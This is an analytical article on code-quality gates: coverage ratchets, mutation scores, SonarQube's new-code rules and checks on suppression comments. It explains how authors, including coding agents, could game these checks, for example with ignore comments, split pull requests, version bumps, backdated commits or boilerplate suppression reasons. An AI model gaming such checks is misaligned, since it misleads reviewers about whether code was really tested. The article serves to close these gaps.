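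Changed-line coverage also doesn't detect the deletion of tests for old code. Codecov's *unexpected coverage changes* gives the example of a developer who removes a function's only test without changing the function. The changed-line figure excludes the function because none of its lines changed. Total coverage falls, which is a good reason to keep a ratchet on it. But neither figure changes if the developer keeps the test and removes its checks.

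The other way to raise coverage without testing anything is to count fewer lines. Most coverage tools let a developer exclude lines with a comment. *Harness-engineering test-coverage-patterns*, a set of instructions for coding agents, gives two such comments for JavaScript, `/* v8 ignore next */` and `/* istanbul ignore next */`, and recommends using them sparingly for code that tests can't reach. lcov, a coverage tool that *Differential coverage* (2020) discusses, can exclude whole files and directories as well as lines marked with comments.

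If the author of the pull request that adds 300 lines and leaves 50 untested puts ignore comments on those 50 lines, changed-line coverage rises from 83.3% (250/300) to 100% (250/250). Total coverage becomes 84% (1,050/1,250), but it would be 80.8% if the ignored lines were counted. A ratchet that updates automatically will then store 84% as the new minimum. If a colleague later removes the comments, total coverage will drop to 80.8% and the gate will fail.

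Exclusions can also sit in configuration files, far from the code they affect. Vitest has a list of files to leave out, and diff-cover has an `--exclude` option. Even without exclusions, Vitest by default counts only files that the tests import, so adding a 200-line file that no test imports doesn't change the total. The team can prevent this by naming its source files in the `coverage.include` setting.

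### A ratchet on the mutation score

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect mistakes, so it can expose tests that check nothing. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

In the `divide` example, a tool might replace the multiplication with division. Both tests still pass, so this mutant survives, and the report would point to the line that nobody had really tested. (The surviving mutant happens to be the correct program.)

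Tests with full coverage can still have a very low mutation score. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that tests written by a language model for one small Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. They then built a system that shows the model which mutants have survived. Tests from this system killed about 89% of the mutants in each of two sets of small programs.

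A team can ratchet this score as it ratchets coverage. MethodAtlas' *Quality gates* describes a Java project that sets a coverage floor and a mutation score floor for every module, with a policy that floors only go up. The module for programs on the Java virtual machine has about 90.9% coverage and a mutation score of 68.6%. The module for Python has 65.7% coverage and a mutation score of 34.9%. These scores suggest that the tests run a fair amount of code without failing when it breaks.

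Some floors are quite loose. The project's policy is to raise a floor when the measured figure exceeds it by about five points, but someone has to do this by hand. The main module has 94.3% coverage and a floor of 70%, so a pull request could remove a large share of its tests and still pass. Its mutation score is 72%, against a floor of 60%. Two modules have a mutation floor of 0%, which they would meet even with no tests.

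The main drawback is time, because the tool has to run tests against each mutant. A full run over all of MethodAtlas' modules takes about 40 minutes on a typical developer's machine. Larson counted 24 pull requests a day in his busiest week, which would require 16 hours of computing per day, and more if an agent ran the gate several times while working on each change. Testing only the modules that a change touches should take much less time. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them, and a floor of 100% is often impossible to meet.

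### How well does coverage predict caught bugs?

Researchers have long disagreed about how well coverage predicts fault detection. The older studies looked mostly at tests written by people. The best known is by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. *Silent Success* (2026) recounts that they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection when they compared suites of the same size, and concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. Size matters because larger suites tend to both run more code and catch more faults.

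Other studies found more support for coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues studied two real systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. According to *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), a study of an industrial program with known faults described coverage as a "sensible and practical measure". Zhang and Mesbah found that effectiveness also correlates strongly with the number of assertions, the statements in a test that check a result, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). This finding fits the `divide` example. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites evidence that tests with higher mutation scores also find more real faults.

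All of these are correlations, but a gate works only if forcing people to raise coverage reduces bugs. It may not, because people who only want to satisfy a number may write worse tests. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) proposes a study of the causal question in 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects.

The most useful evidence on tests written by language models comes from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a known bug and a known fix. The models saw the fixed code in one condition and the buggy code in the other. A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

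When the models saw correct code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. The raw mutation score predicted bug detection equally well. But among tests from the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was usually below 0.2. When the models saw buggy code, coverage was a very weak predictor of bug detection in every comparison.

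This makes a coverage gate less reliable for a coding agent. A team usually gets most of its changes from one or two models, so the weak correlation within a model is more relevant than the strong one across models. The agent is also testing code it has just written, which may be wrong. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a buggy method treated two equal pieces of text as unequal because they had different types, and the model that read the method wrote a test asserting that they were unequal. That test counts fully towards coverage of the lines it runs, and it would kill a mutant that returned the right answer. A mutation ratchet doesn't solve this problem, because it measures whether tests detect changes to the code, on the assumption that the original code is correct.

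There are two reasons to expect agents to do better in practice. The models in the experiment saw only the code, while an agent normally also has a description of the task. The models also dated from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing when code is wrong.

Studies of real pull requests give different estimates of how often coding agents write weak tests. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified individual assertions instead and rated 14.63% of the agents' as weak, somewhat higher than the rate for human-written tests. The figures differ partly because the first study counts file changes and the second counts assertions. A change that only edits a test's input data contains no assertion, even if the test already had a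 good one, so 80.2% probably overstates the problem.

The largest comparison, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that agents' tests are more likely to check nothing. It compared 114,134 pull requests, with and without detectable agent involvement, within the same Java projects. The odds that a newly added test checked a result were 1.71 times higher when an agent had taken part. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed code.

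*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from coding agents and found that about half of those that changed the program itself included no changes to tests. Among merged pull requests that did change tests and whose projects could be built, average changed-line coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java, but only from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. An 80% floor would therefore reject a large share of the Python changes that these projects merged. Agents could respond to the failing gate by writing good tests or by adding more ignore comments.

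Agents often leave error-handling code untested. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests missed 86% of the added lines in error-handling blocks in Java and 81% in Python. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, found the same pattern in tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. The tests tried a missing value in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and their average score for checking error-handling blocks was 0.1 out of 1. People's tests also tend to concentrate on normal inputs. In the pull request with 300 new lines and 83.3% coverage, the 50 untested lines are therefore likely to include much of the error-handling code.

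## What does a gate on new code check, and what does it leave out?

A new-code gate checks only what a change adds or modifies, so it needs no stored record of old faults. The changed-line coverage floors in covgate and diff-cover work this way, and other tools do the same for lint errors and bugs. A new-code gate that forbids `any` would catch the exchange in `orders.ts` that ESLint's count missed, because the line with the added `any` is new regardless of what else the developer fixed.

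The gate also has no slack and no allowance that an author could raise from 3 to 4. But it depends entirely on its definition of "new", and it ignores any fault outside that definition, however serious.

### How SonarQube defines new code

SonarQube, a code checker from Sonar, is a widely documented example. Teams can run it themselves as SonarQube Server or use SonarQube Cloud, which Sonar hosts. A scanner in the team's CI pipeline analyses the code and sends the results to SonarQube, which checks them against the gate and returns a pass or a fail. The default gate, called Sonar way, sets conditions on new code only. According to Sonar's *Understanding quality gates*, the aim is to keep standards high for new code rather than spend a lot of effort on old code.

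For a pull request, new code is whatever differs from the target branch. For the main branch, the team chooses one of four definitions, which Sonar's *Quality standards and new code* sets out for the Server version:

- **Previous version**, the default, counts everything since the first analysis of the project's current version number.
- **Number of days** counts everything from the last 30 days, or another period of up to 90 days.
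- **Specific analysis** counts everything since an analysis that the team picks.
- **Reference branch** counts every difference from another branch and uses no dates.

The choice can determine whether the gate fails. Suppose someone commits a faulty line to the main branch on 20 September and SonarQube analyses the branch on 31 October.

| Definition | Setting | New code starts | The faulty line is |
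|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Version 4.2, first analysed on 10 October | 10 October | Old |
| Number of days | 30 | 1 October | Old |
| Specific analysis | The analysis of 1 September | 1 September | New |
| Reference branch | A release branch without the line | No start date | New |

With a 30-day period for new code, the faulty line can fail the main branch's gate until about 20 October. After that it no longer fails the gate, even though nobody has fixed it. Sonar says that an issue nobody deals with in 30 days becomes part of the overall code. A check against a stored baseline would still fail.

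### How SonarQube dates a fault

SonarQube first works out whether it has seen a fault before. It compares each fault in a file with those from the previous analysis of that file, and Sonar lists three ways for two of them to match. Both must break the same rule, and then one of these must hold:

- The text of the line is the same, ignoring spaces.
- The line number and the message are the same.
- The surrounding block has moved within the file, and the fault is on the same line of the block with the same message.

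SonarQube's matching is less sensitive to edits than most of the keys that lint baselines use to match faults. A developer can re-indent a file or reorder its functions without making old faults look new. SonarQube also checks for renamed files. But it compares faults file by file, so moving a function into a different file should make its old faults look new. The moved lines are also new in the version history, so a developer who moves 300 untested lines would presumably have to write tests for them before the gate passed.

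If a fault has no match, SonarQube gives it a date, which determines whether it falls inside the new-code period. The rule for setting that date changed in SonarQube Server 2026.5, released on 29 September (Sonar, 2026). According to Sonar, earlier versions used the date of the analysis that found the fault, except in cases such as a newly activated rule or a SonarQube upgrade. The new version uses the date of the last commit to the faulty line whenever it can read the version history.

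The change makes the gate fairer to authors, because a new compiler or library version can reveal faults in code that nobody has touched for years. In *SonarQube detects existing code as new code*, Christoph describes what looked like an unfair failure in version 2026.1.2. His team merged a pull request that changed two lines, and the next analysis reported eight new issues and failed the gate. Five of them were in two classes that the pull request hadn't touched and that couldn't call the changed code. A Sonar employee asked whether SonarQube had been unable to read the version history, and Christoph found a possibly related error in the log, but the discussion ended without an answer. Under the new rule, those five issues would have counted as old unless SonarQube really couldn't read the history. When it can't, it still uses the analysis date, so an incomplete copy of the repository tends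 to produce false alarms instead of hiding faults.

The new rule also makes the gate more lenient. Sonar's *LTA to LTA release notes* warn that conditions on new code can change from failing to passing after the upgrade, and advise teams to review gates tuned to the old behaviour.

### The six conditions for agents

In July 2026, Sonar introduced a built-in gate called "Sonar way for agentic AI", which replaced "Sonar way for AI Code". It is meant for projects in which agents write or modify the code. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* lists six conditions, all on new code:

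1. No new reliability issues of severity Low or higher.
2. No new security issues of severity Low or higher.
3. No new maintainability issues of severity Medium or higher.
4. No new dependency risks of severity Low or higher. These are risks that come with the outside libraries a project uses.
5. Test coverage of at least 80%.
6. Duplicated code of no more than 3%.

An agent can therefore add any number of low-severity maintainability issues. Sonar (2026) says the gate tightens checks on security, reliability and dependencies and deliberately loosens those on minor style, so that low-impact findings don't slow agents down. Sonar sells the product, and its account gives no figures on whether projects that use the gate end up with fewer faults.

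The dependency condition matters more with agents, which may install libraries that nobody has vetted. However, it requires a separate subscription, and the gate skips it without one, so many teams will have five conditions instead of six.

None of the six conditions changes what counts as new code, so this gate has the same blind spots as the default one. Its coverage condition also has the weaknesses of any minimum coverage requirement for changed lines.

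### The exemption for small changes

SonarQube ignores the conditions on coverage and duplication until a change has at least 20 new lines. According to Sonar's *Managing your project's quality gate*, which covers Server version 2025.5, this "fudge factor" is on by default and keeps the gate from being too strict with small changes. If a change has two executable lines and the tests miss one, coverage is 50%, which is weak evidence of the author's habits. The Cloud version has the same exemption. The conditions on reliability, security and other issues still apply to small changes.

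Some users are surprised when the exemption applies, and others when it doesn't. In the forum thread *Less than configured minimum coverage on new code*, a user posted a screenshot of a branch with one changed line and 0% coverage that had passed a gate requiring 80%. In *How many min new lines are required for the Quality Gate check*, Aravind reported that a colleague's change had failed with 0% coverage on a single executable line. The reply explained that the exemption's threshold counts all lines, and this change had 144, nearly all of them not executable. Ivanov (2018), in *disable "Some Quality Gate conditions on New Code were ignored*, complained that the exemption had let in technical debt that the team meant to deal with as soon as it appeared.

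Splitting up work gets untested code past the gate. For example, 190 lines without tests fail as one pull request, with 0% coverage, but pass as ten pull requests of 19 lines each. This can happen unintentionally, because reviewers often ask for small pull requests and a team might tell its agents to keep them small.

The untested lines add up on the main branch, so the analysis there can still catch them. If the new-code period contains only those 190 lines, coverage of new code is 0% and the gate fails, but the code is already in the main branch. If the period also includes 810 tested lines from other people, coverage of new code is 810/1,000, or 81%, and the gate passes.

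A team can turn off the exemption for small changes. It could then reduce noise by requiring tests for every new line in a small change, or by limiting the number of untested lines instead of the percentage. The exemption can also be set on the machine that runs the analysis, with the parameter `sonar.qualitygate.ignoreSmallChanges`. If the pipeline's configuration is in the same repository as the code, an author may be able to change the setting there.

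### Faults on lines that nobody changed

A change can cause a fault in code it doesn't touch. Suppose the function `findCustomer` always returns a customer, and nine places in other files use the result without checking for a missing customer. A developer changes the function to return nothing when the customer doesn't exist. The changed lines are fine, but the program can now crash in nine places. A checker that detects this will report the faults at the nine unchanged lines, because the missing checks belong there.

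In SonarQube Server, the pull request passes. Sonar's *Pull request analysis* explains that a fault on an unchanged line gets the date of that line's last commit, so it doesn't count as being on new code. It warns that the first analysis after the merge may report faults that the pull request analysis left out. Pull request analysis also leaves out faults that belong to a whole file rather than a single line.

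Before version 2026.5, the main branch's gate would usually have caught the nine faults after the merge, because SonarQube would have dated them to the analysis that found them. It now dates them to the last commits to the nine lines, which may be years old. The faults then count as old code on the main branch too, so no condition on new code fails at any point, and they appear only in the figures for overall code. A stored count of violations per file would catch them, because the count would rise in every file that calls `findCustomer`.

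Users have complained about this gap for years. In *Pull Request Analysis ignores new issues in changed source file*, Ulf reported that removing a method could leave a variable unused, with no warning until after the merge. A Sonar employee couldn't reproduce that exact example but explained that SonarQube 7.9.1 analysed pull requests in two ways. If it had already analysed the target branch, it showed the faults that the target didn't have. Otherwise, it showed only faults that involved changed lines. Sonar planned to use only the changed-line method from version 8.1, because SonarQube's analysis of the target branch doesn't always match the actual code. Ulf thought this would let many issues through and make the gate unreliable.

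In a later thread, *How much code is actually scanned during PR analysis?*, a user of version 8.9 listed three rules about unused variables whose violations SonarQube had missed for the same reason. The pull requests had removed every use of a variable without changing the line that declared it. An unused variable does little harm, but SonarQube could miss more serious faults in the same way.

According to Sonar's *Pull request analysis* for the Cloud version, SonarQube Cloud still compares the two branches, scanning the latest commit of the pull request and reporting every fault that was missing from the most recent scan of the target branch. It should therefore catch all nine faults in the `findCustomer` example. This is close to what the Hacker News commenter wanted in place of qntm's stored number, because the limit comes from the target branch and the author has no number to edit.

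A gate on new code needs an up-to-date scan of the target branch. In the thread *Sonar cloud has started logging issues in unchanged lines in github PRs*, a pull request failed with 12 "new" issues, none in functions it had changed. The team's CI service had apparently never analysed the main branch, so old faults looked new. The user had tried checking out the full version history and changing the definition of new code, but neither helped. Before finding the cause, a Sonar employee suggested marking the issues as accepted, which would let the pull request pass. If developers get used to doing that, they will probably accept real new faults too.

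Codacy, a code-review service, labels issues outside the changed lines "potential issues". According to its *Pull Requests page*, GitHub may show them as annotations on unchanged files. The reviewer can then see them without having to assume that the author caused them. CodeCheck, a checker from SciTools, compares a whole run with the results file of an earlier one. According to SciTools' *Baseline existing violations (focus on new code)*, it then reports new and fixed violations separately, so that a CI service can fail on the new ones alone. This can catch faults anywhere in the code, but the team has to keep the earlier results. If the file is in the repository, an author can replace it, which brings back the problem of the editable baseline.

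### Moving the reference point

A pull request gate compares the change with the target branch, so an author has few ways to make a new line look old. This is easier to do on the main branch, because three of the four definitions of new code there depend on dates.

Under the "previous version" definition, changing the version number starts a new period. Sonar's *Configuring new code calculation* says that SonarQube reads this number from `pom.xml` or `build.gradle` in projects that use its scanners for the build tools Maven and Gradle. Both files are normally in the repository. If the main branch's gate is failing, a pull request that changes the version from 4.1 to 4.2 can turn the outstanding faults into old code. Every ordinary release also changes the version number, so a reviewer has no particular reason to be suspicious.

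Forgetting to change the version number has the opposite effect. In the thread *New Code on reference branch fails when compared to previous version*, a user's main branch failed because of code more than a year old. The version number apparently hadn't changed since then, so that code still counted as new.

Commit dates can also make newly merged code too old to count as new. If a developer writes code on a branch and merges it 40 days later, some lines may already fall outside a 30-day period. Sonar recommends merging in a way that gives the commits a more recent date, such as squashing them into one. In *Checkstyle CodeSmells NOT classified as 'New Issues'*, a user got faults to count as new by resetting the commit's date to the present just before the analysis. Git also accepts past dates, so backdating a commit could presumably make new faults look old.

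The reference branch definition of new code doesn't depend on dates, but the analysis parameter `sonar.newCode.referenceBranch` overrides the administrator's choice of definition in SonarQube. Somebody who controls that parameter could name a branch that already contains the faulty code, and the comparison would find no difference. Sonar provides the parameter for the first analysis of a branch that SonarQube doesn't know yet.

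### Old code that never improves

A new-code gate doesn't check code that nobody edits. If quanru's project had used one, all 6,468 of its remaining problems could have stayed forever. Sonar argues that overall quality gradually rises because developers usually touch some old code when they add new code. This seems plausible for code that changes often, but a file that works and never needs changing keeps its faults, including any security holes.

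A gate on new code also leaves out problems that a newly activated rule finds in old code. If a team activates a rule that finds 40 places where an attacker could read the database, and all 40 are on lines older than the new-code period, the gate still passes. This makes the rule easy to turn on, but the team has to look at the overall figures to learn about the 40 problems.

The gate can discourage cleanup. SonarQube counts modified lines as new, so a developer who renames a variable on 30 old, untested lines now has 30 new lines with no coverage. To reach 80%, the developer must write tests that run 24 of them, even though the rename only makes the code easier to read. The same rename on 19 lines would pass without any tests. A lint baseline that stores counts doesn't penalise the rename.

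Teams can add conditions on overall code to a SonarQube gate, such as a maximum number of security issues. That would cover the nine callers of `findCustomer` and the 40 database problems. But SonarQube applies these conditions only to the main branch and other long-lived branches. It checks pull requests only against the conditions on new code, so a condition on overall code can stop a release but not the merge that caused the problem.

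## Can a tool catch suppression comments that are new or no longer needed?

Lint baselines and new-code gates count only the findings a checker reports. A suppression comment removes a finding from that report, so the gate never counts it. To close this gap, a team needs to check the suppression comments themselves. Some checks catch new comments and others catch comments that are no longer needed, and people often confuse the two.

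An **unused-suppression check** reports suppression comments that hide nothing, usually because somebody fixed the code and forgot to delete the comment. ESLint, mypy, TypeScript and Ruff, a linter for Python, all offer one. A **new-suppression check** reports suppression comments that weren't in the code before, whatever they hide, and usually requires a separate script or tool.

### Directives that hide nothing

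Here is a leftover directive in JavaScript:

```
// eslint-disable-next-line no-console
const total = price * quantity;
```

ESLint can catch a suppression comment that is no longer needed, such as one that turns off a rule against printing to the console when the next line prints nothing. It reports the comment by default, but only as a warning. According to ESLint's *Configure Rules*, warnings don't affect the exit code, so CI passes unless the team sets `reportUnusedDisableDirectives` to "error".

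In mypy, the team has to turn on the option `warn_unused_ignores`:

```
def area(width: int, height: int) -> int:
    return width * height  # type: ignore
```

This function has no type error, so mypy reports the comment as unused. Such reports are sometimes unhelpful. In an example from mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*, a project supports Python 3.8 and 3.9 and imports a module added in 3.9, so the import needs a suppression comment only under 3.8. The developer can write `# type: ignore[import,unused-ignore]`, because adding `unused-ignore` to the comment on any line also silences the unused-suppression check there.

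Ruff's version is a rule with the code RUF100, which the team also has to turn on:

```
import json  # noqa: F401

print(json.dumps({"total": 5}))
```

F401 is the rule against unused imports, but the last line uses `json`, so the suppression comment is unnecessary. Ruff reports the comment, and `--fix` deletes it. Ruff's *unused-noqa (RUF100)* warns that this may also delete a directive for another tool if it follows on the same line without its own `#`.

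TypeScript has two directives that hide type errors on the next line, and only one of them checks itself:

```
// @ts-ignore
const first: number = 1;

// @ts-expect-error
const second: number = 2;
```

When the line below the comment contains no error, TypeScript ignores `@ts-ignore` but reports an error for `@ts-expect-error`. Josh Goldberg, who implemented `@ts-expect-error`, describes `@ts-ignore` as a last resort for the rare cases where TypeScript's errors are wrong. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) recommends `@ts-expect-error` to teams that want to remove suppressions as soon as the code is valid again, and `@ts-ignore` during an upgrade, when a line may fail under one version and pass under another.

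The programming language Rust offers the same choice between `#[allow(...)]` and `#[expect(...)]`:

```
#[expect(unused_variables)]
let total = 5;
println!("{total}");
```

The last line uses `total`, so the compiler warns that the expected problem didn't occur. With `#[allow(unused_variables)]` it would print nothing. The warning doesn't fail the build unless the team treats warnings as errors.

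Java may get something similar. Archie Cobbs proposed a compiler warning about `@SuppressWarnings` annotations that don't suppress anything (discussed in Joelsson's 2025 reply, *RFR*).

### How many directives are useless?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted suppressions that were no longer needed in real projects. They started with 46 popular open-source Python projects that use Pylint, another linter, and found 7,357 suppression directives in about 6.7 million lines of code, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one, salt, had 3,200.

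Pylint has an option that prints every warning a directive currently hides. The researchers used it on ten of the projects and found that 952 of their 1,873 directives (50.8%) hid nothing. Every project had some of these unneeded directives, including 3 of 104 in kedro and 136 of 138 in yapf.

Some of the 952 may not be ordinary leftovers. Pylint had renamed a rule from `broad-except` to `broad-exception-caught`, and 99 directives still used the old name. Another 21 were for the rule `g-missing-super-call`, which doesn't look like one of Pylint's own, so they may have been useful to developers who had the right extension installed. Counting all 120 as useful would still leave 44% useless.

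Pylint can report useless directives too, but the option is off by default, which probably explains why so many survived. Hu and colleagues found that whenever developers removed a useless directive, it had already been useless in the previous commit.

A useless directive can also become active again. In one project, a method had a directive that turned off the warning about arguments that differ from the parent class. It hid nothing until somebody switched the class to a parent whose method took different arguments. Hu and colleagues found six such cases among the 1,537 directive histories they checked for this kind of problem, and in each the old directive hid a warning that nobody had decided to ignore.

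### Why a fresh directive passes

An unused-suppression check does nothing to stop an author from silencing a real finding. Suppose somebody adds a refund method to `orders.ts`, the file whose ESLint baseline allows three uses of `any`:

```
// eslint-disable-next-line @typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any
refund(order: any) { return order.totl; }
```

The correct field name is `total`. TypeScript would report the misspelling if `order` had its proper type, but `any` turns off that check, and the method returns no amount.

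- The directive hides the fourth `any`, so ESLint's count is still three and the run passes.
- A new-code gate that reads ESLint's results has no new violation to reject, so it passes too.
- The unused-suppression check tests whether the directive hides something. It hides an `any`, so the directive is in use and the check passes.

A month later, a colleague fixes refunds by giving `order` its proper type and correcting the spelling, but forgets to remove the comment. The comment no longer suppresses anything, so ESLint fails the change if the team has set the report of unused directives to "error". The same check had passed the pull request that broke refunds.

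The same happens with every tool above. A `@ts-expect-error` comment over a real type error passes until the error is gone. Ruff has a command for teams moving an existing codebase to it, `ruff check --add-noqa`, that adds a suppression comment to every line with a violation. After it runs, the lint check passes and RUF100 has nothing to report, because every new comment hides a real violation.

These tools are useful for removing suppression comments that are no longer needed, but a team that wants to stop new evasion needs a check on newly added suppressions.

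### Counting directives

The simplest check for new suppression comments is a ratchet that fails when their number rises. Perfetto's script does this for `any`, and would fail on the comment above `refund`.

If a gate only counts directives, authors can swap an old one for a new one. This is much easier than swapping lint violations, because they can make room by deleting a useless comment without fixing anything. In yapf, somebody could replace the 136 useless directives with 136 that hide real faults, and the total would still be 138.

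The two kinds of check work best together. If a team removes its unused directives and then makes the unused-suppression check blocking, every remaining directive hides a finding. Deleting one brings that finding back, and the author has to deal with it before adding a new directive elsewhere.

A count also depends on finding every form of directive. Ruff accepts `# noqa`, `# ruff: ignore[...]`, `# ruff: file-ignore[...]`, paired `# ruff: disable[...]` and `# ruff: enable[...]` comments, and the older `# flake8: noqa`. An older script that searches only for `noqa` would miss most of these. In ESLint, a comment such as `/* eslint eqeqeq: "off" */` turns a rule off without containing the word "disable". A separate ESLint setting, off by default, reports comments of this kind that change nothing.

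### Keying directives by place

cleat, a small open-source set of quality gates for projects with coding agents, stores the places where directives occur instead of a total. Its gate for this is called "escapes". It rejects any new use of a pattern that switches a check off, and it has patterns for nine languages. They include `any` and `# type: ignore`, and also `.skip`, which stops a test from running, and `|| true`, which makes a failing shell command look successful. Another is `unwrap()`, a Rust call that crashes the program if an operation has failed, which saves the author from handling the failure.

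cleat's README demonstrates the gate with a Python file that holds one four-line function. The user adds this as the fifth line:

```
x = f(1)  # type: ignore
```

The gate fails and prints the file, the line number and the words "type ignore". Mypy would normally find nothing wrong with the call in this example, so its unused-suppression check should also report the comment. If the line had contained a real type error, mypy's check would have accepted the comment, but cleat's gate would still have failed.

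Storing the location of each directive prevents the swap in yapf. Deleting an old directive only allows a new one in the same location, so one added elsewhere still fails. As with lint baselines, moving code can make accepted directives look new. cleat calls a location a "site", and its README doesn't define the term further.

A new-code gate that searches the added lines for directives gives a similar result without a stored list.

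### Old directives that hide new faults

A file-wide directive, like the ones Zip's script added, also hides faults added later. Neither kind of check catches this, because the directive is neither unused nor new. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a directive came to hide more warnings, at least 184 more in all. In one test file, a directive on line 15 hid three warnings about private attributes when a developer added it. It later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute and at least 264 lines further down.

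Usually the author of the new code had little reason to know about the directive. In 36 of the 59 cases, someone other than the person who edited the file when the extra warnings appeared had added the directive. The two changes were 231 days apart on average.

Of the 59 directives, 34 covered a whole file and only 4 covered a single line, although single-line directives are far more common in general. A ban on file-wide directives would prevent most of these cases. A ratchet could also count the hidden findings instead of the comments. Pylint already lists them, and in the test file the count would have gone from 3 to 59.

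### Rules about what a directive must contain

Some teams allow new directives but restrict how people write them.

Tools commonly require a suppression comment to name the rule it turns off. In one of mypy's examples, a developer knowingly assigns a number to a text field and silences the error, but has also misspelled the field's name. A plain `# type: ignore` hides both errors, but with `# type: ignore[assignment]`, mypy still reports the misspelling. The option `ignore-without-code` makes mypy reject the plain form.

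Naming the rule in a suppression comment limits the damage if the comment is careless, but it won't stop someone who wants to hide a particular finding, because the checker prints the rule's name next to the error and the author can copy it into the comment.

Blanket directives, which turn off every rule at once, are worth forbidding because they can also turn off the check for unused directives. The comment `# ruff: noqa` exempts a whole file from all of Ruff's rules, including that check (RUF100), so Ruff can't report the comment as unused. In *Fix RUF100 to detect unused file-level noqa directives with specific codes*, the contributor who fixed a related bug left this behavior unchanged, arguing that a blanket directive should exempt everything. Ruff's newer paired comments must name at least one rule.

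A team can also require **a written reason**. ESLint lets authors put one after two hyphens in the directive:

```
// eslint-disable-next-line no-console -- the command-line tool prints its result here
console.log(total);
```

According to Learning TypeScript (2025), the account for Goldberg's book, a typescript-eslint rule rejects `@ts-ignore` and accepts `@ts-expect-error` only with an explanation of more than three characters. *Add unexplained-noqa rule* (tjkuson, 2023) proposes a similar rule for Ruff. Its example is a suppression comment on a comparison with an empty string, with a note that the code is meant to test for an empty string and not for any value that counts as false. A reviewer can check that reason against the code.

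A tool can check only that a reason is present. "Legacy code" meets a three-character minimum but gives a reviewer nothing to check. The rule is also partly meant as a deterrent, because a person who has to write a reason may decide that fixing the code is less trouble. That deterrent is probably weaker for a language model, which can easily produce a plausible sentence.

### When the checker is wrong

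Sometimes suppressing a warning is correct. In the student projects that Hu and colleagues also studied, the checker PMD reported 51 false alarms because its parser couldn't handle `async` and `await`, two common JavaScript keywords. In one example, it flagged an error-handling block as unnecessary, so a student who followed the warning would have deleted the error handling.

The table shows how each check treats a new directive on a false alarm like this one, a new directive on a real fault, and an old directive that suppresses nothing.

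| Check | New, hides a real fault | New, hides a false alarm | Old, hides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused-suppression check | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ratchet on the number of directives | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Stored list of places | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Required rule name | Passes if named | Passes if named | Passes if named |
| Required reason | Passes with any reason | Passes with any reason | Passes with any reason |
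| ESLint's `noInlineConfig` | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Each check treats a real fault and a false alarm identically. A tool that could distinguish them wouldn't have raised the false alarm.

The unused-suppression check requires no extra work at first from an author who is right to suppress a warning. When PMD's developers fix the parser, the directive will no longer hide anything, and a check of this kind would report that it can be removed. If a reason is required, the author has to write one sentence, and the false alarm is easy to explain.

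A ratchet that stores the number of suppression comments, or a list of their locations, blocks a change that adds another one until somebody raises the number or adds the new location. This is slower, but it makes a person look at the suppression comment, as long as the team doesn't let the author approve it.

`noInlineConfig` makes ESLint ignore every directive in the code. A developer who gets a false alarm must then rewrite correct code or turn the rule off in the configuration file. ESLint generally recommends using configuration files where possible, because they treat the whole project consistently. But a configuration entry covers at least a whole file, so turning a rule off because of one false alarm could hide real faults elsewhere in that file.

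### Why people suppress warnings

How much these costs matter depends on how often a suppression is justified. Hu and colleagues studied why developers suppress warnings by reading commits, writing to developers and analysing student reports. They classified 206 suppressed warnings from professional Python projects. Of these, 63 (31%) were false positives. In another 73 cases (35%), the project deliberately followed a different convention from Pylint's. Developers accepted the warning but decided that fixing it was too much work for too little benefit in only 26 cases (13%).

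An earlier study of Java code, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), searched 1,425 open-source projects that used the bug finders FindBugs or SpotBugs. It found 168 projects with exclusions in configuration files and 91 with suppression annotations in the code. Two of the researchers then read samples of both and classified the reasons for them.

| Reason | Configuration entries (368) | Annotations (340) |
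|---|---|---|
| False positive | 5% | 4% |
| Technical debt, a real problem left unfixed | 27% | 34% |
| Unactionable, where the code needs no change | 68% | 61% |

The false positive rate looks far lower than in the Python study, but much of the difference comes from definitions. Liargkovas and colleagues counted a warning as a false positive only if the tool misidentified the pattern. If the tool found the pattern but assumed something untrue about the code, they counted the warning as unactionable. For example, SpotBugs warns when a Java class defines its own equality test without a matching `hashCode` method, which may not matter in a particular program. Including warnings based on such mistaken assumptions raises the false positive rate to 45% for configuration entries and 38% for annotations, close to the Python figure.

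Technical debt made up a third of the annotations, and most of it was minor. Annotations on problems the researchers judged easy to fix made up 28% of the whole sample. A check for new suppressions would have made little extra work for the developers who wrote them, since the fixes were small.

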